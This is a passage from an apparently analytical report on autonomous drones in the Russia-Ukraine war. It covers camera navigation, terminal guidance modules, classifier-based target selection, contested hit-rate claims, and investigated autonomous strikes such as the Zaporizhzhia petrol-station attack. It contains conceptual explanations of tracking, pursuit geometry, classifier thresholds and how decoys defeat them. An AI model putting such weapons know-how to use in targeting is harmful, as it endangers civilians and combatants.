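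Accounts differ sharply on how well Susanin works and how many drones have it. In October the Russian war correspondent Andrei Filatov claimed in Moskovsky Komsomolets' *«Неуязвимы для РЭБ»* (2026) that Russian forces had begun using it on a mass scale. 24 Kanal's *Не реагує на РЕБ* (2026) reports that in December Beskrestnov described it as still in field trials, imperfect and inaccurate. The captured units prove that Russia has used it, but not how often. Beskrestnov is more credible than Filatov, since he has been warning about Russian optical navigation and has little reason to play it down.

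He expects cheap cruise missiles guided by such images to fly in large numbers in 2027. This is one man's forecast, though a plausible one. Dolintse believes Russia's progress depends on its terrain database and its supply of modules, and he thinks the modules may come from China.

### How many drones fly themselves

The evidence on Ukraine's side is broader but no more exact. Its defence ministry says visual navigation is part of its "middle strike" weapons, which attack supply routes, depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front. Russian jamming is often heavy more than 50 km behind the front. The ministry has not published what share of these weapons have visual navigation.

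One of these weapons is the American-made Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used over 10,000 in three months, most with AI guidance and targeting. That software also detects and tracks targets, so the figure covers more than navigation. Even if every Hornet had hit something, they would account for only about 1.5 percent of the roughly 679,000 verified drone strikes Ukraine counted from June to August.

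The Hornet article also cites a Russian security services source, who told the state news agency TASS in September that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while operators still control some of those sent at high-value targets. According to Vesti's account of the TASS article (2026), the source had noticed that medium and large drones start to manoeuvre when Russian troops fire at them, and inferred that some were flying autonomously. This reasoning is weak, because a pilot could have made the same manoeuvres. The conclusion is still plausible, since keeping a radio link to a drone deep inside Russia is difficult, but it is not based on a count of drones.

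Drones can fly a programmed route without a camera. Beskrestnov told UNIAN that most strike and reconnaissance drones still navigate by satellite. This fits an April Reuters report, cited by Centrum.cz, that Ukrainian jamming stopped nearly half of Russia's Shahed-type drones on some nights. The drones it stopped evidently could not navigate by camera, although some of the others may have done so.

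Visual navigation does not always replace the pilot. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* summarises the ministry's description, in which operators fly the middle-strike drones to the target area and the software then takes over. Until then, the pilot may be using the camera only to work out where the drone is.

For years Russia's drones attacked Kyiv along programmed routes, but then Russia tried having pilots steer some of them live by radio to hit bridges, warehouses and petrol stations. Ukraine responded with a second jamming system around the capital to disrupt the radio link. Russia has turned to optical navigation, which needs no pilot, partly to get past both jamming systems.

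### A person still sets the destination

On a programmed flight, a weapon steers itself, possibly for hours, without needing anyone to approve its course corrections. No other step of a strike is fully automated on as many long-range weapons. Pilots still fly most FPV drones, which are far more numerous, toward their targets.

Replacing a satellite receiver with a camera makes a drone harder to jam, but a person still chooses where it goes. The software only estimates the drone's position and how to reach the chosen point. According to TSN, Susanin suits fixed targets whose coordinates the crew entered before launch, but it cannot find a moving vehicle or follow a mobile missile launcher.

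An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200 km flight without an operator could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, told UNN that her company compares camera images with a map for the final correction, but that a human should make the final decision.

Software that controls the steering could in principle fly the drone anywhere its fuel allows, but a program that only matches pictures of the ground cannot recognise a different target or choose between targets. For the drone to defect, somebody would have to give the program new coordinates or new code.

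A drone that navigates by matching terrain can use the same camera and computer to recognise vehicles, if it has the software. Russia's V2U drone navigates without satellites and, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, also selects its own targets. Finding a camera and a small computer in a drone's wreckage therefore does not prove that the drone could only navigate.

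## Terminal guidance over the last stretch to the target

Once a pilot has marked a target, the camera and small computer that keep a drone on course can also guide it over the last few hundred metres. Ukraine has bought growing numbers of drones with this terminal guidance software since 2024, but most figures on how well it works come from people who make, buy or rely on it.

### From the pilot's mark to the impact

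In its 2025 paper, CSIS described VGI-9, a Ukrainian system that drone makers considered one of the most widely used. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code that prevents anyone who captures the drone from using its targeting function. The pilot then flies manually to the target area, watching a video feed with an enlarged picture in one corner. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area.

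When a target appears, the pilot locks on and the drone descends on the selected point by itself. If the radio link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim with one stick, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes a competing module called TFL-1, showed CSIS a similar process. The pilot saw a moving truck in the zoomed picture and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network kept correcting the truck's outline.

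The tracker has to find the same truck in every new frame. In the simplest version, it stores the patch of pixels inside the square. When the next frame arrives, perhaps a thirtieth of a second later, it compares the patch with the pixels at each position near the last one and takes the best match as the truck's new position. A truck at 40 km/h moves only about 37 centimetres between frames, so the search area can be small. The truck grows and changes shape in the picture as the drone approaches, so the tracker has to keep updating the stored patch.

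The flight computer then turns the truck's position in the picture into a steering command. If the truck is parked, the computer can steer to keep it in the centre of the picture. If the truck is driving across the drone's path, this method sends the drone into a curve behind it. It is better to aim ahead of the truck, so that the direction to it stays constant while the distance shrinks. For a truck crossing at 10 metres per second and a drone flying at 20, the drone has to head 30 degrees in front of the truck. A quadcopter also tilts whenever it turns or speeds up, which shifts the whole picture, so the computer uses gyroscopes to separate the drone's movement from the truck's.

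All of this happens on board, so the drone can stay locked on the target after losing its radio link. CSIS found that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach about 200 to 300 metres. If the pilot marks the target when the drone is 500 metres away, the drone takes over before it enters the jammed zone. At 20 metres per second, the last 300 metres take 15 seconds, in which a truck at 40 km/h travels about 170 metres. A drone coasting without guidance would miss the truck by a wide margin.

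Terminal guidance can help even without jamming, because the computer on the drone doesn't have to wait for a radio signal. CSIS put the signal delay for pilots at two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 36 km/h moves 20 to 30 metres.

Accounts of the handover distance vary. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, put it at the last 100 to 1,000 metres in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. The Fourth Law gives 500 metres for its module, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results*.

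### How a lock breaks

Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but does not understand the situation as an operator does. The lock can therefore break when smoke hides the truck, when a second truck of the same model in a convoy matches the stored patch as well as the first, or when the road runs under trees and the best match is a piece of foliage.

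Designers have to decide how quickly the tracker should update its stored image patch. If it updates in every frame, it adapts as a truck grows in the picture, but it can switch to a branch that crosses in front. If it updates more slowly, it is more likely to stay locked on the truck when the branch crosses, but it may lose the truck at a corner.

Some software can also search for a lost target and lock on again. If a truck disappears under trees, the software might predict where it will come out, or look for anything that resembles a truck. If two trucks then drive out, the program has to pick one, a small decision that is already close to target selection.

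Small targets are hard to track because they cover so few pixels. Take a camera whose picture is 720 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees. Near the centre, an object's width in pixels is about 360 times its width in metres, divided by its distance in metres:

| Distance | Truck seen from the side (6 m) | Soldier (0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 4 pixels | less than 1 pixel |
| 200 m | 11 pixels | 1 pixel |
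| 100 m | 22 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 50 m | 43 pixels | 4 pixels |

A camera with more pixels or a narrower view does better, but costs more or makes the drone harder to fly. This calculation fits a Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint, reported in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). After almost two years of testing, the manufacturer said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. It called the technology still "raw", but said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones that fly longer distances.

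Russia had similar trouble earlier with image-based locks, which it began using on its Lancet-3 loitering munition in the second half of 2023. The institute describes combat footage, published in January 2024, in which a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The swerve is consistent with the lock jumping to a better-matching patch of the image, though the footage does not show the cause. Breaking Defense reported that Russia apparently abandoned the feature for a time.

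A drone with a good lock may still not destroy its target. CSIS found that drone crews expected a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone would probably hit a tank but not necessarily a weak spot.

Russian troops have also tried decoys. In November 2026 they were placing uniformed dummies beside pickup trucks with mock machine guns, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), which found no reliable data on whether this works. Against a drone with only terminal guidance, a dummy has to fool the pilot who marks the target. The software will then follow the dummy as easily as it would a soldier, and probably more easily, because the dummy doesn't move.

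### What a module costs

CSIS put the price of The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100. In September 2025 the Ukrainian manufacturer Vyriy listed a drone with the built-in module for 18,500 hryvnias (about $448 at the time), according to DroneXL (2026).

The company's chief executive, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said that the module raised a drone's cost by roughly 10 percent. If the CSIS price is right, the increase is nearer 13 to 29 percent, because the same drone without the module would cost about $350 to $400. This is still cheap, since a module that adds 20 percent to the price pays for itself once it produces 20 percent more hits per drone, even without counting the value of the crew's time.

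DroneXL calculated that the module would cut the cost of each successful strike by 40 to 70 percent if it added 10 to 20 percent to the price and produced two to four times as many hits. The calculation is correct, but it depends on the company's own hit figures.

### Hit rates and who counted them

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS, which reported that automated guidance raised the success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. CSIS based this on interviews with several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers. That is stronger evidence than one company's claim, but people in the same small industry may be repeating the same estimate, and the paper describes no trial or sortie log to support it.

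The comparison also depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 10 to 70 percent is sevenfold, while a rise from 20 to 80 percent is fourfold. CSIS describes the gain as three to four times, so it evidently assumed the higher starting rate. Elsewhere in the paper, operators put the success rate at 10 to 15 percent for most missions with cheap FPV drones, but at 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. For those pilots, success would become 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely if the rate rose to 70 to 80 percent.

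The Fourth Law's claims have varied too. Defence Connect quoted a two- to fivefold increase in mission success, while Azhnyuk told UNITED24 Media in September 2025 that strikes had become two to four times as effective. When Vyriy began fitting the module, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data.

All of the first ten test launches hit their targets, according to a Le Monde report relayed by RBC-Ukraine. That is a small sample, and a module that hit only 74 percent of the time would still hit all ten targets in about one such test in 20. Companies also have more reason to publicise a test with ten hits than one with six.

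After the test, army units asked for 30 more of the modules, and about 20 brigades went on to use them, according to UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming*. In a company announcement carried by dev.ua, Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, whose pilots have flown with the module since March 2025, called it a system that really works. The orders are some evidence that the module helps, since units at the front have little reason to keep ordering a useless part, but they don't show how much the hit rate rose.

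Jajcay counted his team's sorties himself and had no product to sell. His account mentions no terminal guidance, so his figures offer a rough baseline for judging it. The team's success rate was 43 percent, but it fell to between 20 and 30 percent if he included requests that the team had to decline.

His records also include failures that guidance could not prevent. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off. In about 10 percent of sorties, the drone hit the target but the charge did not explode. Wind, rain, snow and fog kept drones on the ground. In winter it was dark for 14 hours a day, and drones with night vision were scarce and cost twice as much.

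Terminal guidance could have saved some of the 31 percent of sorties that enemy jamming brought down. If it had saved all of them, and their charges had failed as often as those of the other sorties that reached a target, the success rate would have been about 68 percent instead of 43, or 1.6 times as high. If it had saved only half, because the rest lost their link before the pilot could see a target, the rate would have been about 56 percent, or 1.3 times as high. This estimate leaves out pilot errors, some of which guidance might also have prevented.

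A fivefold gain is possible only if fewer than one sortie in five succeeds to begin with. The largest claims could therefore be true for new pilots in heavily jammed sectors, but not for a team like Jajcay's. Software that replaces a pilot's skill should help the least skilled most, which fits CSIS's finding that soldiers can learn the automated functions in less than a day. But a pilot still has to fly the drone close enough to mark the target.

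Jajcay's tour ended in 2025, before these modules were common. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Jajcay's disillusionment was justified at the time, but that AI guidance has since largely solved the problem of jamming. Jamming plausibly stops fewer drones now that the modules have spread, but the available hit rates are too weak as evidence to show that the problem is largely solved.

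### The trial of September 2026

In 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry, which buys these guidance modules, ran its own test of them with Brave1. They invited seven companies to try their modules on the same task, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. It was the first large trial of this technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

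The seven companies used multirotor drones larger than 10 inches that could carry at least 2 kg. Each drone had to fly 2 kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their products for procurement.

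The whole trial involved at most 21 attempts. A company with a mediocre module could pass by luck, and one with a good module could fail. If every attempt is independent and all seven modules have the same true hit rate, the chances are as follows:

| True hit rate | Chance that one company passes | Chance that at least six of seven pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% |
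| 70% | 78% | 53% |
| 90% | 97% | 98% |

As a group, the modules probably hit more than half the time under these conditions. The result is consistent with the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS reported, but it is also consistent with 90 percent. It is weak evidence about any one company's module, because a module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing.

The conditions were also easier than combat in some respects. The flight was short compared with the distances of up to 10 kilometres that Jajcay described. In its announcement, the ministry did not give the vehicle's speed or the number of hits, or mention jamming, smoke or trees. But the vehicle was moving, and 500 metres was the distance at which the manufacturer interviewed in May 2025 had said FPV cameras failed. At least six companies have since solved that problem on larger drones.

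The ministry and Brave1 are not neutral testers. Brave1's strategic aim is to spread automatic guidance as widely as possible through the army, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). But they also bear the consequences of what they buy, and one company failed the task they set.

It is not entirely clear whether a person or software picked the target. The ministry wrote that each drone had to "detect and acquire" the vehicle, which could mean that software found it before anyone marked it. The ministry also stressed that a human still decides whether to strike. Who picks the target hardly matters with one vehicle on a test range, but it would matter on a road with civilian traffic.

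### From 10,000 drones to a tenfold rise

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones on order. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher, because that figure included only drones that definitely had the software. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, although Ukraine had published no such target.

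The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using drones with AI or machine learning at scale. Both had turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025, which is compatible with the institute's finding if most of the growth came later in the year.

Azhnyuk forecast in September 2025 that most drones at the front would have similar systems within six to nine months, or by June 2026, dev.ua reported. The forecast was probably wrong, because the ministry was still saying in September 2026 that automatic guidance needed to be scaled up. The ministry's stated goal, which has no date, is to put machine vision and AI on all front-line drones, RBC-Ukraine reported in August. More than 200 Ukrainian companies now make drones that use AI, and units can choose from 46 AI products in the state's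 online shop.

In July 2026, Ukraine's Skyfall and the Swiss-American company Auterion began a much larger delivery of 50,000 Shrike FPV drones, according to *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). Each drone carries Skynode S, a small computer that runs Auterion's guidance software. The German government is paying, and workers in Germany install the computers.

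The order for 50,000 drones is five times that of 2024, but only about a week's supply at the 2025 rate of more than 200,000 a month. The shared software matters as much as the number of drones for correlated defection, because one flaw could affect all of them. But a person must still launch each drone and designate its target, so a shared flaw would most likely cause the drones to miss.

The ministry's broadest claim is that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between the beginning of 2026 and September. It didn't give a starting number, say whether it was comparing single months, or specify which kinds of guidance it included. The total number of verified drone strikes increased about 2.4-fold between January and August, according to monthly figures in UA.News. If the two series are comparable, the share of strikes with AI guidance would have roughly quadrupled.

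A tenfold rise from a low base is plausible. Axe reports that fixed-wing "middle strike" drones with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026. These drones suit terminal guidance better than quadcopters, if what the manufacturer said in 2025 still holds. They also need it more, because they fly so far from their operators. In 2025, CSIS reported that even the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone that can hit refineries more than 1,000 km away, still relied mainly on manual control for its final approach.

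Less is known about Russia. In May 2025 it announced serial production of Tyuvik, a light attack drone that its developers said could strike by itself after an operator had chosen the target. In October 2026 a representative of The Fourth Law told LB.ua that it was probably too early to speak of mass use by Russia. But Ukrainians were discovering a new Russian system every two or three weeks, and the representative expected Russia to scale up very quickly once it had a stable design.

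A Ukrainian air force colonel, Yurii Cherevashenko, said that Russia had fitted jet-powered Geran-4 drones with machine vision that can recognise and track targets, but that the scale was hard to judge, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. In late September a jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Fixed coordinates may not be enough to hit a locomotive, since it can move after the drone is launched, but the hit alone does not prove that software guided the drone.

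### Interceptors that home on Shaheds

Ukraine also uses terminal guidance against Russia's long-range drones. According to RBC-Ukraine, the interceptor flies itself to a Shahed once the operator has locked onto it, which helps in bad weather, under jamming or when the pilot makes a mistake. A tracker has fewer objects to confuse with the target in the sky than along a tree line, but aerial targets move much faster. A jet-powered drone at 500 km/h covers about 14 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a short delay in the pilot's video can cause a miss.

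Terminal guidance is a priority for Ukraine's developers. Brave1 runs a secure data platform where more than 100 companies train software on real battlefield images. The platform focuses mainly on aerial targets, and its images come from daylight and thermal cameras in varied weather and at different times of day.

Interceptor drones flew almost 55 percent more sorties in March 2026 than in February, and in May they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). The figures are Ukrainian and do not separate interceptors that homed by themselves from those a pilot flew all the way.

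In the week of 22 to 28 November, Ukraine stopped 77 percent of 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds but 91 percent of the slower drones and decoys, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Both rates include kills by aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming, so they do not measure how well interceptors home in on their targets.

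## Weapons that find and choose their own targets

Terminal guidance software needs a pilot to mark a target first. Without one, a drone needs other software to find possible targets and choose among them. Ukrainian investigators say Russia has been testing drones with such software in combat since at least May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister says his country has tested its own. Accounts differ on whether a person chooses targets for the Hornet, which Ukraine uses in large numbers.

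### What replaces the pilot's mark

The main component is a classifier, a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images to sort objects into classes such as "military truck" or "person". On a drone, the software draws boxes around the objects in each video frame and gives each box a class and a score between 0 and 1. Classes with a score of 0.9 may be correct much less often than nine times out of ten, for example if the training images showed summer fields and the drone is flying over snow.

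Image recognition needs only a small share of the computing power a drone can carry. A Russian drone called the MS001 carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin that can perform 67 trillion operations per second, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A small recognition network that needs about 30 billion operations per image would use little more than 1 percent of that capacity to analyse 30 images a second.

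The drone also needs a search area, a threshold and a selection rule. The search area is the part of the map where it may attack. The computer checks this area against its estimate of the drone's position, so if the estimate has drifted by 180 metres, the drone can attack a vehicle 180 metres outside the boundary.

The threshold is the lowest score that permits an attack, and the selection rule determines which object the drone attacks if several reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.85 and the camera sees a fuel tanker that scores 0.88, an army truck that scores 0.94, and a bus that the software has mislabelled as a truck with a score of 0.86. The bus is closest. The drone attacks the truck if the rule is to choose the highest score, the tanker if tankers have priority, and the bus if the rule is to choose the nearest object.

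Someone also has to decide what the drone does if it finds no target. It could fly home, crash in an empty field or dive at fixed coordinates.

*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* (Euromaidan Press, April 2026) describes a demonstration by the German developer Merlin Hipp of software that scores Russian vehicles in this way. Some close vehicles reached 90 percent, while those in the background scored lower. A drone set to attack only above a high score would have to fly quite close to a target first. Hipp said his model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 percent certainty, but gave no figure for how often it labels something else as a Russian target.

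### How rare errors add up

As an invented example, suppose a drone searches for five minutes and analyses ten frames a second, or 3,000 frames in all. Its software raises a false alarm in one frame in 10,000, and the drone attacks at the first alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the search is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 percent.

A tractor that looks like an army truck in one frame will usually look like one in the next, so it is more realistic to count objects than frames. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate these errors only if every frame were an independent test.

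In a hypothetical example, three roads carry 200 vehicles each. At an ordinary threshold, the software correctly flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of the civilian ones. At a strict threshold, it flags 60 percent of the military vehicles and 0.5 percent of the civilian ones.

| Road | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Civilian share of flagged vehicles, ordinary threshold | Civilian share, strict threshold |
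|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the front | 190 | 10 | 0.3% | less than 0.1% |
| Supply road with mixed traffic | 100 | 100 | 5% | 0.8% |
| Far behind the front | 10 | 190 | 51% | 14% |

On the last road, the software flags 9 military vehicles and 9.5 civilian ones on average at the ordinary threshold. Only the traffic differs between the three roads, so a test at the front does little to predict how the weapon will behave 150 km further back.

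The strict threshold helps, but it makes the drone ignore four in ten military vehicles instead of one in ten. If an army sent 1,000 drones to the last road and each attacked one flagged vehicle at random, about 140 would still hit civilians. An army that loses many drones because they found nothing to attack also has a reason to lower the threshold again.

The available judgements suggest that the software does not yet identify targets better than human pilots. It could in principle do so, because pilots also mistake civilians for soldiers. In March 2025 an analyst told GZERO Media that Ukraine had a drone that could find a target and decide to strike it, but did not allow it to do so because there were too many false positives. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets, including tanks, that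 human pilots could see. Lowering the level of confidence the software needs to identify a target would reduce these misses but produce more false positives.

The most recent of these judgements comes from Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank. He said in December 2026 that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), which relays a BBC report. Neither Lee nor the officer gave an error rate.

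An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. After Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airbases, the Russians repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this could confuse software that expects an aircraft to look like its stored image. The dummies that Russian troops place beside pickup trucks could work similarly, because they only have to fool the classifier when no pilot is choosing the target.

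Even a correct label may not establish that an object is a military target. A classifier can recognise a fuel tanker, but a picture of it doesn't show whether the fuel is for an army or a village petrol station.

### Libya and Bakhmut

The first widely reported case, involving Kargu-2 drones in Libya, came before Russia's full-scale invasion. A 2021 United Nations report described what the drones could do without a data link, but did not establish that one had chosen a human target by itself or that anyone had died in such an attack. The case is therefore weak evidence that autonomous weapons have killed people.

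In a more explicit claim from Ukraine, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company, told New Scientist that his drones killed Russian soldiers in a test in 2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. As Kokhanovskyy describes the test in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the drones sent back no video and had no other link, so nobody could have approved the attacks as they happened. He said that his company had not repeated the test.

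If the account is true, people chose only the area, and these drones were autonomous weapons under both the Pentagon and Red Cross definitions. But the claim comes from a drone maker, and according to a later article in Small Wars Journal, Kyiv has not confirmed it and probably won't. There is no video from the drones, so someone must have established by other means that two soldiers died and that these drones killed them.

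### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for an attack on Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 km from the front. On 6 July 2026 about six small fixed-wing drones flew in without emitting radio signals. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, one was heading for a petrol station but failed to get round a nearby building. The drone hit a wall and exploded, killing two men and a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets.

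Kramer (2026) investigated the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, interviewing air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They told him that once the drone was close to the station, it had chosen its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

The first clue was that the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have steered them, approved their targets or stopped them on the way. But a drone that flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a fuller version of the investigation, makes the same point but adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. This argument is weak, because visual navigation also needs a capable computer, and these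 drones carried terrain images for this.

The case therefore depends mostly on the code. Ukrainian officials said that the Nvidia module was not encrypted, so they could read which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. Nvidia confirmed from The Times' photographs that the computers from two drones were Jetson Orins, but the description of the software comes from the officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Their account is still more specific than most claims about autonomous weapons, and another laboratory could check it.

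It's less clear that the software selected the target. In Kramer's account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and it then picked a point to hit. Hindustan Times says that in the same attack operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target. On Kramer's account, one could argue that people selected the petrol station and the software chose only the aim point. The drone would then be close to a weapon with terminal guidance, such as a missile that steers for the middle of a ship chosen by the people who fired it.

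On one reading, the drone could attack any propane tank it recognised, so it might have struck another petrol station if it had passed one on the way. Its operators would then have chosen only an area and a class of object. On the other reading, the recognition software switched on only at the programmed coordinates, so the operators had chosen the station. It is unclear from the published accounts which was the case.

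Other findings from the city support the first possibility. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* relays a second Times article, which reported that the computers had learned to identify a range of possible targets. Investigators who analyzed the chip found that drones tested in the city between May and July left the decision to strike entirely to the computer, while earlier models needed a pilot to confirm the target. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the July drone to Kramer more modestly, as a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

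The drones in these tests were probably autonomous weapons under both definitions. The flight of 6 July is a less clear case, because its operators knew which petrol station they were attacking. No person or program selected the three people who died. The drone killed them because it could not get round a building, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have failed in the same way.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) soon made a broader claim, reporting that experts believed these were the first deaths inflicted by Russia "without a human in the loop". That claim is wrong if it includes mines, which also kill without anyone approving the attack.

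### From tests to dozens of drones a day

Russia had already tried self-targeting on the V2U, a fixed-wing loitering munition with the same Nvidia computer. But according to Antena 3, some V2U tests involved only terminal guidance, so you can't tell from a drone's model alone whether a person picked its target.

The V2U probably also served to develop software for cheaper drones. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, believes Russia uses it to train its neural network. In early July he reported that a Molniya, the mass-produced plywood drone, had hit a Ukrainian installation with only a camera and a computer on board, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. He had previously seen this arrangement only on the V2U. He warned that drone detectors would no longer protect people, presumably because they pick up radio signals and the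 drone sends none.

The numbers had grown by October, when Beskrestnov said that Ukrainian forces were detecting dozens of autonomous Molniyas each day around Zaporizhzhia (UA.News, *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*). Even two dozen a day would be more than 700 a month. He also described a drone from occupied Crimea that found a specific target in a Ukrainian port by itself.

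The number of detections is a poor measure of how many drones chose their own targets. A Molniya that follows landmarks to fixed coordinates looks the same in the air as one that searches for trucks, and neither needs a radio. UA.News describes the drones as able to navigate by landmarks and carry out specific tasks without constant communication, which would fit both. Beskrestnov did not say how many were searching, and investigators would have to read the software from a good sample of wrecks to find out. Some of the drones probably chose their own targets, given what investigators had already found in the same city, but the share could be small.

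Even so, these reports make some recent assessments out of date. In April 2026 Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon yet combined navigation, detection, selection and attack. One interviewee, a Ukrainian drone developer who goes by "Walrus", disagreed, saying that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months. The tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026.

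In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in September that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of them was plausible within a few years. If most of the Molniyas that Beskrestnov counted choose their own targets, Russia reached the lower end of that range in one sector within weeks.

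### The attacks on Kyiv in December

Russia's larger Geran drones have also acquired cameras and recognition software. Litnarovych (2025) reported in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* that the first Geran with an AI module found in Ukraine, in June 2025, also had a radio link that let operators control it from up to 150 km away. A person could therefore have chosen its target. Beskrestnov has since described a version called Geran Seeker with automatic target recognition, and Lee says that Russia is using AI-equipped Gerans against Kyiv.

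On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at Kyiv within five hours, according to Ukrainian air force figures in UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). Most looked like the Geran-5. Russian strikes killed ten people in the capital that day and at least 24 across the country, and another four died in a Kyiv shopping centre on 3 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026). Drones may not have caused all of these deaths.

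Beskrestnov blamed autonomous guidance. Kyiv's jamming blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, he said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*, so the drones were hitting the city essentially "at random". He described one program that keeps a drone searching until it runs out of fuel if it can't identify its target, and another with which it may attack without having identified anything precisely.

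A drone with the first program would be an autonomous weapon if it could choose a target that nobody had entered. Adevărul reports that Russia launches Geran-5s from about 400 km away, and their range of about 1,000 km would let them fly up to another 600 km while searching. A drone with the second program does hardly any selecting. People choose the city, and the drone comes down somewhere in it, as an inaccurate unguided missile would.

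The Kyiv attacks are weaker evidence of automatic target selection than the Zaporizhzhia drones. Beskrestnov gave his explanation on Facebook the same day, before investigators could have analysed much wreckage. "Autonomous guidance" may also mean navigation by camera. That same month, he called Susanin, the optical unit found on Geran-5s, inaccurate. An inaccurate navigation unit could scatter drones across a city without any of them choosing a target.

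The electronics also don't show whether the drone or an operator picks the target. When the Geran-5 first appeared in January, Ukrainian intelligence found a flight computer based on a Raspberry Pi (a cheap hobbyist computer) and modems for mobile networks. Where it has coverage, a modem could let an operator see through the drone's camera and pick the target. Later Geran-5s may carry different equipment.

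### Who chooses the Hornet's targets

The largest disputed deployment is the one in Rozouvan's report, of more than 10,000 Hornets, most of them AI-guided. The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone from Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Ukrainian units have had it since spring 2025, according to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*.

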